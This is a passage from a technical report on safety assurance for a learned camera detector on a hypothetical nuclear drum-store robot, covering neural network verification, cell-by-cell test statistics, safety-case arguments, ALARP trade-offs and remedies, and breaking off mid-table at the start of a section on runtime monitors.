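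Many verification programs work by calculating bounds. Suppose one neuron in a small network computes 2x, another computes x, and the output is the first minus the second. For x between 0 and 1, the true output also lies between 0 and 1. A program that bounds each neuron separately puts the first between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so its bounds on the output are −1 and 2. Splitting the region at 0.5 and repeating the calculation for each half tightens the combined bounds to −0.5 and 1.5, which is enough to prove that the output never falls below −0.6. Better programs track how the neurons depend on each other, but large networks can still need an enormous number of splits.

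The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. A region of inputs is therefore a block of physical conditions, like a cell. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, say that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

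The competition also included much larger networks, among them an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 cases in the main part of the competition, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. Network size is thus no longer the only obstacle, and for a camera detector it is a smaller one than describing a useful region of inputs.

In most of the image tests, the region consists of one picture and small changes to its pixels. The proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer for every picture in the region, but it does not cover a picture of the same worker taken from a step to the left. Another test uses actual camera movements in a room, but only of around 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards. At 1.5 m/s, the drum robot moves 150 millimetres between one picture and the next. Covering that distance with regions 0.02 millimetres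 wide would take 7,500 proofs for one worker in one position.

Researchers can get closer to physical conditions by placing a second network in front of the first. In one test that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a generator network turns a distance and four numbers for the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The program checks whether the estimate stays close to the original distance over a small range of all five numbers. Another test does the same for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. For the drum robot, a generator could take the light level and the worker's distance, and a proof could then cover part of a real cell. But the proof would be about generated pictures, so the supplier would have to validate the generator in the same way as a simulator.

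Verification programs can also be wrong. Three of the seven in the competition gave a total of 62 incorrect or unsupported answers in the main part, although 55 of these came from a program whose developer describes its proofs as unsound. The organisers found counterexamples that broke the condition on one computer but not on another, because of rounding differences. When they accepted counterexamples that failed by a tiny margin, the number of programs with incorrect answers rose to five, but the winner had none under either rule.

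In March 2026, Adelard still described black-box testing, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, as one of the few ways to examine a trained model. That description is still fair for the robot's camera detector. If the supplier also used a small network to turn speed and distance into a braking command, it could verify that network over whole cells, much as researchers did with ACAS Xu, and reserve the 299 runs per cell for the detector.

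## Checking that the operational envelope lies inside both regions

Once all three regions have been drawn, a reviewer, preferably someone who drew none of them, must decide whether the operational envelope O lies inside both the safe region S and the effective region E. The reviewer plots all three on the same axes, divides O into cells, and records each cell as shown to be inside, shown to be outside, or not known.

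### Converting three descriptions to the same axes

The operator, analyst and supplier may well have used different variables. In the drum store, the operator describes O by speed and light in lux, while the analyst limits only speed (v ≤ 1.79 m/s). The supplier might have sorted its test runs by the camera's exposure setting.

S does not depend on light level, so the reviewer can extend it across every light level after checking the conditions the analyst held fixed. The limit assumes a clear view of 3 metres. A robot driving at 1.0 m/s needs 1.5 metres to stop, so if a rack in one narrow aisle cuts the view to 1.4 metres, that aisle lies outside S even though its speed and light look acceptable. The reviewer should also check the assumptions that the floor is dry, that the robot carries the heaviest drum and that workers stand still.

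Converting between measures adds error. Suppose the exposure setting gives the light level only to within 20 lux. Runs the supplier filed under 200 to 300 lux may then have taken place anywhere from 180 to 320 lux, so some results near the edges may belong to a neighbouring cell. The reviewer should count a cell as inside only if it passes however the uncertain runs are divided between it and its neighbours. A light meter beside the dummy would make the conversion unnecessary.

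If the parties used cells of different sizes, the reviewer can divide the space at every edge any of them used. But a pass for a large cell doesn't guarantee that each smaller cell within it would pass. Suppose the supplier has 299 clean runs between 200 and 300 lux, and the operator needs only 200 to 250. About 150 of the runs fall in that range, and they show only that the miss rate there is at most 2%. Merging cells doesn't cause this problem, because if the miss rate is below 1% in each of two cells, it is below 1% in any mixture of them.

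### Going through the drum store cell by cell

On the common grid, O has twelve cells. The supplier's test plan also had twelve cells, but not the same twelve, because it followed the operator's first description of O. A reviewer who only counted cells would miss the difference.

| Part of O | Cells | In S? | In E? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–500 lux, up to 1.5 m/s | 9 | Yes, if the detector works | Yes, no misses | Inside |
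| 100–200 lux, up to 1.0 m/s | 2 | Yes, if the detector works | No, 2% missed | Outside |
| 40–100 lux, up to 0.5 m/s | 1 | Yes, if the detector works | Never tested | Not known |

A cell is classed as inside only if the evidence shows it is inside both regions, and as outside if the evidence shows it is outside either one. The remaining cells are classed as unknown. Two cells are outside, which refutes containment whatever the results of tests under a failed lamp. The third dim cell from the supplier's plan is outside O, so its failure is not evidence against containment.

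ONR recommends a hazard analysis for each way an operator might deploy an AI system. If the drum robot also had a mode for following a worker on foot, the analyst would have to derive S again for that mode, and the reviewer would need a second table.

### At every point or on average

Containment can mean that the detector is good enough everywhere in O or that it is good enough on average. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, express a similar contrast in formulas. Let i be an input, A(i) the assumption that it comes from the intended conditions, M(i) the component's output, and G(i, M(i)) the guarantee that the output must satisfy. The strict version is

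for every i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

In the drum store, this would require the detector to report every worker everywhere in O. Since realistic components always make some errors, Burton and Herd replace it with a probability,

P(G(i, M(i)) given A(i)) ≥ AC,

which weights each input by how often it occurs in use. AC is the acceptance criterion, such as 99% of workers detected.

The containment rule applies to every point, but nobody can run hundreds of tests at every combination of speed and light. So in practice, the pointwise claim is that each cell meets the 1% limit, whereas the averaged claim is that O as a whole meets it.

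The drum robot satisfies one of the two claims but not the other. Suppose 8% of encounters with workers happen in the dim band, from 100 to 200 lux, and nearly all the rest happen in brighter light, where the tests found no misses. The observed average miss rate is 0.08 × 2% = 0.16%, well under the 1% limit, but the miss rate in the dim band is 2%, which exceeds it.

In experiments, Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, found that single figures for common performance measures tend to be too optimistic. The reviewer should therefore also calculate an upper bound on the miss rate. If encounters in bright light are spread evenly over the nine cells, the miss rate is at most about 0.14% there and at most about 3.5% in the two dim cells, with 95% confidence in both bounds together. Even if 0.1% of encounters happen under a failed lamp and the detector misses every worker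 there, the average miss rate calculated from these bounds is still only about 0.5%.

The averaged claim is therefore well supported, and it would remain true even if the detector detected nothing under a failed lamp. It is useful for estimating total harm. With 200 encounters a year, a miss rate of 0.16% means about one miss every three years, and an operator needs a figure like this to compare the robot with forklift trucks. But the claim is defensible only if the operational profile is accurate and stays accurate, a miss does about the same harm everywhere, and the risk does not fall mainly on a few people.

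The drum store may not meet these conditions. If the same two workers do all the inspections in the old aisles, they bear most of the risk, and the detector misses them at twice the permitted rate. If the site later clears those aisles and the dim band's share rises to 60%, the average rises to 1.2% even if the detector doesn't change.

The share for failed lamps is doubtful too, because it comes from the robot's working hours. About 17 lamps fail each year, and someone has to replace each one. If the robot met the person replacing the lamp on four of these occasions, those meetings would make up 2% of the year's encounters, twenty times the assumed share.

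The wording of a requirement can also allow averaging. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must detect any stop sign on its path in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 signs in every frame and the other five in none. A tester who pools all the frames gets 95% and passes the detector, although the car drives past five signs without detecting them. The requirement protects people only if the tester applies it to each sign separately.

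Averaging in this way is unsuitable for the safe region, because a robot that drives at an unsafe 4 m/s for one minute a day can still have an acceptable average speed.

### Confidence in twelve cells together

The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately, and the 5% risk of passing a bad one adds up over a map of many cells. If the miss rate were exactly 1% in all twelve cells, the chance that at least one of them would pass is

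1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The supplier can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% among the twelve cells. Each bad cell may then pass with a probability of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.42%, and the supplier needs

n = ln(0.05/12) / ln(0.99) ≈ 545.3,

or 546 clean runs per cell and 6,552 in all. At two minutes a run, that takes about 218 hours, against 120 hours for the original plan. The chance that the map of E contains any bad cell is then at most 5%, however many of the twelve are bad.

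The correction is unnecessary if the operator commits in advance to accepting the envelope only if all twelve cells pass, and to rejecting it otherwise. The operator then accepts a bad envelope only if every bad cell passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5% even with 299 runs per cell. But operators will often want to keep the cells that passed and do something about the rest. The drum-store operator wants to do this, so the nine bright cells need 247 more clean runs each.

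A plan that allows no misses can reject a good detector even in one cell, and is much more likely to do so over twelve. A detector that misses 0.1% of workers, a tenth of the limit, would complete all 6,552 runs without a miss only about once in 700 attempts. A plan that allows two misses per cell needs about 950 runs in each, but the same detector would pass in all twelve cells about 40% of the time.

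### Known and unknown conditions

ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a broken part or a software bug, because the system's design or performance is inadequate for some condition it meets. It divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. The drum store has examples of each:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
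| **Known** | 1.2 m/s in 300 lux, where the tests found no misses | 0.8 m/s in 150 lux, where the detector missed 2% of dummies |
| **Unknown** | 0.4 m/s under a failed lamp, if the detector copes | 0.4 m/s under a failed lamp, if the detector does not cope |

The failed-lamp strip appears twice because nobody can tell which entry is true. It counts as unknown because nobody knows how the detector behaves there, even though everyone involved knows the strip exists. Burton and Herd similarly treat a condition as unknown if developers did not consider it in the training and test data.

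If the strip counts as safe because nobody has seen a miss there, the supplier benefits from not testing it. Counting it as known to be unsafe is cautious, but the operator might then pay for emergency lighting when ten hours of tests could have shown that the detector works without it. Testing shows whether a condition is safe, but making an unsafe condition safe requires changing the detector, the store or the job.

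Tested cells can also contain unknown conditions. The brightest cells looked known and safe until the drum-store team thought of the wet floor. A reviewer who counts only the blank cells will therefore underestimate how much is unknown.

The four areas also concern only safety. At 0.2 m/s in 150 lux, the bumper protects workers if nobody is using a ladder, so the condition is known and safe. However, the detector does not perform its function there, so the condition lies outside E and breaks the containment rule.

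### Writing the claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building the part that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, which a team can repeat as problems come up:

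1. **Scoping.** The team describes the system and its environment and decides which safety requirements the detector has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** It turns these into measurable targets, such as at most 1% of workers missed at distance d(v), and specifies the range of conditions.
3. **Data.** It collects separate data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** It trains candidate models, chooses one and records the reasons.
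5. **Verification.** It tests the model on data that the developers have not used, independently of the development work.
6. **Deployment.** It installs the model and checks that the earlier assumptions still hold.

Each stage has an argument pattern, a template of claims in which the team fills in the details. The top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements "in the defined environment", which for the drum robot is O. The team provides the evidence for E at the verification stage, where it has to argue that its test data are sufficient for the operating context. The argument for S relies on the assumption that the hazard analysis identified the right requirements. The justification for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

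The pattern has no single claim that O ⊆ S ∩ E. The reviewer has to assemble it from the description of the environment, the verification results and the system's hazard analysis, which may be in different documents. This makes it easy to miss a strip that the operator added late, such as the one under a failed lamp.

Paterson and colleagues come closest to an explicit containment check in an illustrative example about fog. They add increasing amounts of artificial fog to pictures of road signs, and the detector's precision falls below the required level at 0.5 on their fog scale. If fog never exceeds 0.5 in normal operation, the detector meets the requirement. This checks O ⊆ E along one axis, and it works only if someone can convert real fog to the artificial scale.

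Fog is one of six features in their example, along with rain, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. With three or four levels each, they make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may never occur. Covering them all at 299 clean runs each would take 516,672 runs. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to reach its target "over the features and ranges of variability". A reviewer should ask whether this means in every combination or on average over all of them.

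They also recommend filling the verification data with difficult but realistic cases, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the team would have to reweight the results by the operational profile before using them to support an averaged claim.

### Doubts about each link

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety-case templates at Adelard for Dstl, the UK government's defence research laboratory. The templates divide an argument into claims, the reasoning that connects them, and evidence. Splitting a claim into parts requires a *side claim* that justifies the split. For example, the claim that the detector is good enough throughout O might split into twelve claims, one per cell. The side claim is that the cells cover all of O and that the separate results support a conclusion about the whole.

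Both the untested strip and the correction for twelve cells belong in this side claim. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their outlines for brevity, but they note that a real safety case has to state and justify them. A reviewer who finds twelve passed cells and no side claim should ask for one.

The templates also make room for *defeaters*, which are reasons to reject or doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the misses in dim light. An undercutting defeater removes support without showing the opposite, such as the discovery that all the dummies wore the same outfit. For the drum robot, a reviewer might raise these doubts:

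| Link in the argument | Doubt | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| O matches the real store | Do workers go where a lamp has failed more often than the profile assumes? | Maintenance and entry records |
| S covers the hazards | Is the view really 3 metres in every aisle? | Measured sight lines |
| E meets the condition behind S | S relies on the detector reporting *every* worker, but E allows 1% misses. | A risk calculation for the remaining misses |
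| The runs represent their cell | Did any of the dummies kneel? | A record of posture, outfit and position for each run |
| The cells add up to O | Is any strip missing, and how certain is the whole map? | The cell-by-cell record and the corrected number of runs |
| The tested detector is the installed one | Does the robot's computer run the same version? | Repeat runs on the installed robot |

The last doubt is whether the detector will perform as well in the car as it did in development. In the road-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library than the developers used. This library stores the model's numbers less precisely, which may make the detector perform worse. Paterson and colleagues therefore have the team repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

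Bloomfield and colleagues discuss calculating how much each doubt should lower confidence in a claim, but describe this as a research topic. Reviewers will often have to judge whether an answer has made a doubt insignificant. Competent reviewers can disagree about that, but if the safety case lists the doubts, they can at least see where they disagree.

### The demand for proof of completeness

A stricter reviewer might reject the whole argument because nobody has proved that the list of conditions is complete. This objection is serious, because nobody on the team had thought of the wet floor.

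Burton and Herd accept that such proof is unavailable for complex systems such as automated cars, because nobody can fully describe how often each condition will occur. There will always be some difference between the failure rate that developers estimate and the one that users experience, and developers cannot measure this difference in advance. Burton and Herd analyse it with a four-level scale of uncertainty by Dow:

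- Chance in the world itself, such as whether the next worker happens to be one whom the detector misses.
- Limited statistical confidence, such as the remaining 5% risk after 299 clean runs.
- Incomplete or irrelevant evidence, such as dummies that differ from real workers.
- Ignorance of how things are connected, such as not knowing that a wet floor matters.

More runs of the same kind reduce only the statistical uncertainty. After a million runs without failure on a dry floor, the team would know no more about how the component behaves on a wet one. Burton and Herd expect reviewers to rely largely on qualitative judgement for the last level.

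Burton and Herd propose identifying the remaining doubts, arguing that they are small enough to accept, and restricting the conditions of use where the doubts are too large. In one example, they suggest requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not, because developers cannot fully define what counts as a pedestrian. In the drum store, a detector required to report anything in the aisle would not need to recognise a kneeling worker in a white suit as a person. Observations during operation can then confirm or contradict the remaining assumptions.

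Rueß and Burton suggest in passing that, by analogy with ALARP, developers should carry this work far enough to be as certain "as reasonably possible". They do not say how much certainty is reasonable, so this standard cannot settle a dispute about a particular cell. More recently, in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) proposed several extensions to conventional safety assurance, but claimed only that together these may partly reduce the gaps.

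This reply to the demand for proof is convincing, because the evidence for conventional equipment is not complete in that sense either. The detector is still harder to predict than the brakes, which matters more when the operator has less control over the surroundings. The drum store's operator can decide who comes through the door, what they wear and when the floor gets washed. A car manufacturer controls none of this on a public road, so the same twelve clean cells would be weaker evidence there.

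## What to do when the effective region cannot be shown to cover the envelope

The review of the drum store found three cells of the operational envelope O that the effective region could not be shown to cover. In the two cells at 100 to 200 lux, the detector misses 2% of workers, which is twice the limit. In the third, where a lamp has failed, nobody has tested the detector. The right remedy for each gap depends on its cause.

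### Sorting the gaps by cause

Some gaps arise because the owner never finished describing O, as with the wet floor. The owner has to complete the description before other measures can close these gaps. In its sandbox project, ONR found that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point, which makes failures hard to identify.

The detector failed its tests in the dim cells, so more runs will not help there. The failed-lamp strip is a gap only because nobody has tested it. The supplier can switch off a lamp and carry out the 546 runs that a map of twelve cells requires in about 18 hours, which is quick enough to do before trying any other remedy. But some conditions cannot be tested. A leaking drum might give off enough radiation to speckle the camera's pictures, and no one will open a drum to test the detector. Adelard's study for ONR calls for data on accidents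 and on failures of other equipment, but notes that such events make up a tiny fraction of real data. Where testing is impossible, the operator has to leave the condition out of O or make the robot safe without relying on the detector.

### Shrinking the envelope

The operator can take the dim aisles out of O. This works if the robot can still do its job without them and a monitor keeps it out of the excluded conditions. The robot spends 9.9% of its 2,000 hours a year in these aisles, so about 198 hours of its work would go back to forklift trucks. Their drivers receive a radiation dose, and trucks hit people too. The site's total risk could therefore rise even though the robot's own record improves.

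Shrinking the envelope can also go too far in small steps. A site that excludes the dim aisles, then wet days, then busy shifts may end up with a robot that passes every check but moves hardly any drums.

### Retraining or adjusting the detector

The supplier could instead enlarge the effective region E. If the detector overlooks dark overalls in front of dark drums, the supplier can collect more pictures of that combination and retrain the detector. Adelard suggests giving extra weight to cases where a failure would be hazardous, for instance by training a leak detector on more kinds of leak than the plant would normally produce. Such data may be scarce. In ONR's project, developers of a weld-inspection system had few examples of defects because the manufacturing was so good.

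Verifying a retrained component takes 218 hours, because the supplier has to repeat the tests in all twelve cells, for a total of 6,552 clean runs. Retraining fails if the image does not contain the necessary information. When a worker looks as black to the camera as the drum behind them, the component cannot learn to tell the two apart, and the robot needs a better camera.

An adjustment that takes less work is to change the balance between misses and false alarms, which ONR calls the operating point. A detector typically gives each possible person a score and reports only those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold in dim light should reduce the misses, but the robot will also halt for more shadows. The network and its bright-light threshold stay the same, so only the two dim cells need new tests, about 36 hours in all. The adjustment cannot help with workers whose scores are close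 to zero.

### Changing the store

More lamps could raise the old aisles above 200 lux, so that the failing cells no longer occur in normal use. Adelard pairs extra lighting with monitoring of the light level, since lamps fail. The supplier should not simply count the relit aisles among the bright cells that passed. If the tests of those cells took place in the wide part of the store, the racks in the narrow aisles will cast different shadows, and the two relit cells will need their own 36 hours of tests. People fitting the lamps would also work at height beside radioactive drums for a few days, and the operator has to weigh that temporary risk against years of better detection.

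Another change is to keep people out of the dim aisles while the robot is in them. Every worker who enters one could take a key from a panel, and the robot would be locked out until all the keys are back. A miss in those aisles could then hurt nobody, but the robot and the workers doing inspections would have to wait for each other. The arrangement fails when a worker follows a colleague in without taking a key.

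ONR's October 2025 guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ranks eliminating a hazard above reducing it, and reducing it above controlling it. It also ranks engineered protection above rules for people. Under this ranking, the operator should consider the keys before the lamps, though the keys depend partly on a rule.

### Making failures tolerable

The remaining remedies leave the detector's weakness in place. The operator then has to justify using a component that will sometimes fail, and Adelard names three claims that could do this:

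- The system tolerates the failure, so no hazard follows.
- The failure could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people prevent it.
- The failure could cause a hazard, but the component prevents or reduces greater risks, and the remaining risk is ALARP.

Most systems will need more than one of these, because different hazards call for different claims.

The first claim fits a robot that slows in the dim aisles to 0.25 m/s, the highest speed at which its bumper makes contact harmless. If the robot spends half of its working hours driving at the speed limit and the rest handling drums, slowing down increases its driving time in the dim aisles from 99 to 396 hours a year. The extra 297 hours are 15% of its working time.

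Slowing down also means the robot meets more people, because it now spends 495 hours a year in these aisles, up from 198. If encounters rise in proportion, from 16 to 40 a year, a 2% miss rate leads to as many as 0.8 touches a year, compared with one miss every three years at the old speed. Contacts become more frequent, but they injure nobody if the analyst is right about the bumper.

The slower robot still breaks the containment rule as long as the limit is 1%, since the detector misses just as many workers at low speed. But that limit came from a hazard analysis in which a miss could injure someone. At 0.25 m/s a miss only interrupts the work, so the analyst may justify a looser limit, say 10%. About half of the 299 runs in the slowest dim cell took place below 0.25 m/s. If they include three of the six misses, the miss rate there is at most about 5%, and E covers the slow strip without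 any change to the detector. The new limit has to be based on how many touches the workers can accept and the bumper can withstand. If the supplier chooses 10% because the detector meets it, passing the check doesn't show that the miss rate is acceptable.

A speed cap of 0.25 m/s is practical in a tenth of the store but would be impractical everywhere, because the same work would then take about 6,800 hours a year, more than three times as long as now. A simple cart that follows a painted line and stops when it touches something might then do the job just as well. This illustrates Adelard's warning that tight limits remove much of the reason for using a learned component.

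### Checking outputs and handing over

Some systems can verify each of the learned component's outputs before anyone acts on it. Adelard's examples are modelling an AI-generated design and testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the real plant. The component can then still be useful if it fails most of the time, because an engineer looking for one good design can throw away the bad ones.

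This works only where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In the drum store, conventional software can check a planned route against a map of the racks, but not a report that the aisle is empty, because a program that could do that would be a better detector than the learned one.

A conventional device can still take over a narrower task. With the laser scanner described earlier, the robot could drive at 0.6 m/s, and working in the dim aisles would take 66 extra hours a year instead of the 297 needed at 0.25 m/s. But the scanner reacts to any object, so the designers would have to make an exception for the drum that the robot is about to pick up, and each exception could make the scanner miss a worker crouching beside the drum.

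The remaining option is to have a person take responsibility for the part of the envelope that the effective region has not been shown to cover. Adelard distinguishes systems that act only on request, systems in which a person takes part in every key decision, and systems that a person merely supervises. It considers the second the most realistic for nuclear uses. Supervision is weak, probably because hardly anyone stays alert for events as rare as the robot's misses. In the dim aisles, a supervisor would see 16 encounters a year and one miss every three years. Adelard also warns that people come to trust a system that usually works and to ignore one that raises many false alarms.

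Remote driving gives the person something to do, but it takes at least 198 hours of labour a year. The driver sees dark overalls through the same camera and in the same dim light as the robot, so the supplier would have to test the driver as well. The operator also has to keep drivers in practice when the robot does nine tenths of the work.

### Accepting the risk

The third claim allows some risk to remain. ONR's guide reduces the ALARP test to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it? The operator may refuse a measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is *grossly disproportionate* to the reduction in risk. Showing that the robot is safer than forklift trucks is therefore not enough, because better lighting may make it safer still.

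The judgement is mainly qualitative, but a calculation can support it. Suppose that one miss in ten in the dim aisles injures someone, that preventing such an injury is worth £50,000, and that the robot will work for ten years. The expected harm is then

0.32 misses a year × 0.1 × £50,000 × 10 years = £16,000.

New lamps and their tests cost £20,000. If the relit cells pass, the miss rate falls from 2% to at most 1%, which prevents harm worth £8,000 to £16,000. The cost exceeds the benefit, but John Locke, a former head of the UK's Health and Safety Executive, suggested at a public inquiry that the cost of protecting workers could be up to three times the benefit before it became grossly disproportionate. With a factor of three, the operator must spend up to £24,000 even on the lower estimate of the benefit, so it must fit the lamps.

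The result is sensitive to the share of misses that cause an injury, which nobody has measured. If only one miss in thirty did, the lower figure would be £8,000 and the operator could refuse the measure. ONR expects an analysis of how such uncertain inputs affect the result, and does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the whole argument. ONR also disregards whether the operator can afford the measure.

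The factor is in dispute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, notes that the gross disproportion test was described in the UK's highest court in 2011 as an "unjustified gloss" on the law. The government plans to define gross disproportion in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR (2026) is waiting for a government panel on tolerable nuclear risk before it updates its own risk framework. An operator who refuses the lamps today on a factor of one is relying on a change in the law that may not happen.

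Another complaint is about how much evidence to require. Industry representatives who helped to develop the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* found it hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and said that this sometimes leads to needlessly cautious decisions. That is a fair objection to requiring another clean run after thousands of them, but it does not justify skipping tests in the failed-lamp strip, where there is no miss rate to use in the calculation and 18 hours of tests would provide one.

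### Comparing the remedies for the dim aisles

Under the assumptions made so far, the remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | Misses or touches | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the aisles | None by the robot | 198 hours of its work go to forklift trucks | The trucks may be more dangerous |
| Retrain | Unknown until tested | New data and 218 hours of tests | Other cells may get worse |
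| Lower the threshold | Unknown until tested | 36 hours of tests, more false stops | Some workers get almost no score |
| Add lamps | At most one miss in six years | £20,000 | Lamps fail |
| Keep people out with keys | None | Waiting on both sides | A worker skips the key |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s | Up to 0.8 touches a year | 297 hours | A touch can topple a ladder |
| Add a scanner, slow to 0.6 m/s | One miss in about two years, left to the scanner | The scanner and 66 hours | Anything outside the beam |
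| Drive remotely | Unknown until tested | At least 198 hours of labour | The driver has the same dim picture |
| Accept the risk | One miss in three years | None | Lamps are affordable under the ALARP test |

The operator can apply the remedies in sequence. ONR's guide points out that a quick, simple measure can bring an early benefit while the operator prepares a fuller one. The operator could slow the robot the same day, ban ladders from the aisles while the robot is there, order the lamps, and restore 1.0 m/s when the relit cells have passed. Retraining seems a worse choice for a weakness confined to a tenth of the store, but it would make much more sense for a supplier with a hundred customers who all have dim aisles.

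Sometimes none of this is enough and the system should not go into use. Adelard doubts that an operator can justify automation if a failure, or the work of recovering from it, is far more hazardous than the original task. If the robot tends to get stuck between drums in the most radioactive aisle, the people who free it may receive more radiation than the robot spares others. A small benefit on some inputs is also unlikely to justify significant new hazards. Staying with forklift trucks has risks too, which the operator has to assess with the same care.

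### Nuclear uses on paper and in trials

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), the companion to its study, sorts nuclear uses into four categories and proposes that the simpler and less critical ones come first. The route map was written with plant control systems in mind, so the drum-store examples are only analogies.

| Category | Published example | Drum-store analogy |
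|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting which parts need maintenance | Choosing the order in which to move the drums |
| Safety-related, but the rest of the system bounds it | Control of an output within hard limits | Driving at 0.25 m/s behind the bumper |
| Safety-related and hard to bound, with tolerable consequences | A neural network whose decisions a simpler model can veto | Driving at 1.0 m/s on the detector alone, if collisions cause only minor injuries |
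| Safety-critical, constrained and justified by a balance of risks | None given | The same, if a collision could break open a drum |

The same detector appears in three of the four rows. Its category depends much more on what surrounds it and what a failure could cause than on how good the detector is.

The route map also grades risk by whether a failure can be detected. Undetectable failures raise the grade from low to medium for a safety-related function and from medium to high for a safety-critical one. A missed worker is an undetectable failure, because a report of an empty aisle looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The robot can always stand still, but this safe state is of limited value because an undetected failure does not trigger it.

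ONR's sandbox project, which ended in March 2026, shows how site operators intend to use these arguments. All the applications it examined were proposals or systems in development.

In the first, AI inspects radiographs of welds, flags those with defects and clears the others. A radiographer reviews every film with a defect that needs action but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is to detect 90% of such defects with 95% confidence, which is already the industry standard. By the formula used for the drum robot, 29 detections in a row would demonstrate this. A system that meets the target could still clear one serious defect in ten. If the radiographer samples one cleared film in twenty, a missed defect has a 5% chance of being found, so sampling is far more useful for measuring the system's performance than for catching individual errors. The site's other layers of protection have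 to deal with the missed defects that sampling doesn't find.

In the second, AI is used to assess how drops of radioactive sludge deform and to recommend how full to fill a storage skip. The provisional target is to judge at least two out of three drops correctly. A target this low is reasonable only because a qualified person makes the final decision.

The third picks out particular waste items for sorting, currently with about 80% accuracy. The manual process it would replace puts no items in the wrong category, and the developers aim to match that. A conventional gamma detector checks the radioactivity of the items the AI picks. As described, this check can catch a wrongly chosen item but not one that the AI overlooks, which is the same problem as in the drum store.

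ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is a weak endorsement, since ONR also says that everything depends on the detailed design. In some of the applications, the AI played only a small part and other steps in the work partly compensated for its failures, so the project provides little evidence about cases where safety depends on the AI.

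An international exercise reached a similar position. RegLab, run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), brings regulators, plant operators and developers together to work through a hypothetical case. Its first cycle looked at AI that detects anomalies in live plant data, and NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes a two-day workshop in Toronto in October 2025 with about 30 participants. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that explaining the AI's outputs is not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that the foundation remains defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection that would all have to fail before harm occurs. This is informed opinion about a hypothetical system, but it comes from people who would have to approve or operate a real one. It favours Adelard's second claim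 over trust in the component.

### Operating where effectiveness is unproven

The hardest case is when something else guarantees the system's safety but nobody has shown that the system is effective. The failed-lamp strip is an example if the robot slows to 0.25 m/s there. The containment rule forbids operating in such cases.

There is a reasonable case for allowing the component to operate anyway. Adelard regards real data from the intended application as the most representative, and some of that data comes only from operation. A ban would also leave the old method in place, with whatever risks it has. ONR sees value in trials and early operation, provided that robust controls let the system fail safely. Operators can begin with strict controls, count misses and false alarms, and relax the controls that prove unnecessary. The system has to be designed from the start to allow these changes.

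ALARP still requires a reason to prefer the AI. Adelard's route map adds that even a system with no safety function can raise risk if it fails often, because the failures put stress on other equipment and on operators.

Suppose the drum robot's bumper fails once in 1,000 touches. If the robot encounters workers in the dim aisles 40 times a year and its detector misses 2% of them, the bumper will fail on a missed worker about once in 1,250 years. If the detector missed every worker, this would happen about once in 25 years. Because no real bumper is perfect, the detector's performance affects safety, even though the guarantee was supposed to hold whatever the detector did.

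The guarantee also does not cover the person on a ladder replacing the failed lamp, so the robot must not be in the aisle during the replacement, even at 0.25 m/s.

With that rule in place, a trial seems defensible if the bumper is reliable enough even when the detector finds nobody, and if the operator decides beforehand how many touches will end the trial. ONR does not generally accept short duration as a justification in itself. The operator must also show a benefit without assuming that the detector works. This is easy enough under a failed lamp, because the robot would otherwise stop halfway down the aisle with a drum on board.

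But such a trial enlarges E slowly. At 40 encounters a year in the dim aisles, collecting the 546 needed for one cell would take almost 14 years, and the failed-lamp strip would take far longer. Deliberate tests take 18 hours. Operation is more useful for finding situations the tests left out, such as a worker sitting down against a drum to eat lunch.

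## Monitoring the boundaries in operation

Excluding the dim aisles from the operational envelope O protects workers only if something keeps the robot out of those aisles. A monitor does this by checking the system as it runs and acting when the system nears or crosses a boundary. According to Adelard's study for ONR, any system with a learned component needs such controls.

### What each kind of monitor watches

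Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What it watches | Boundary it mainly guards | Drum-store example | Main weakness |
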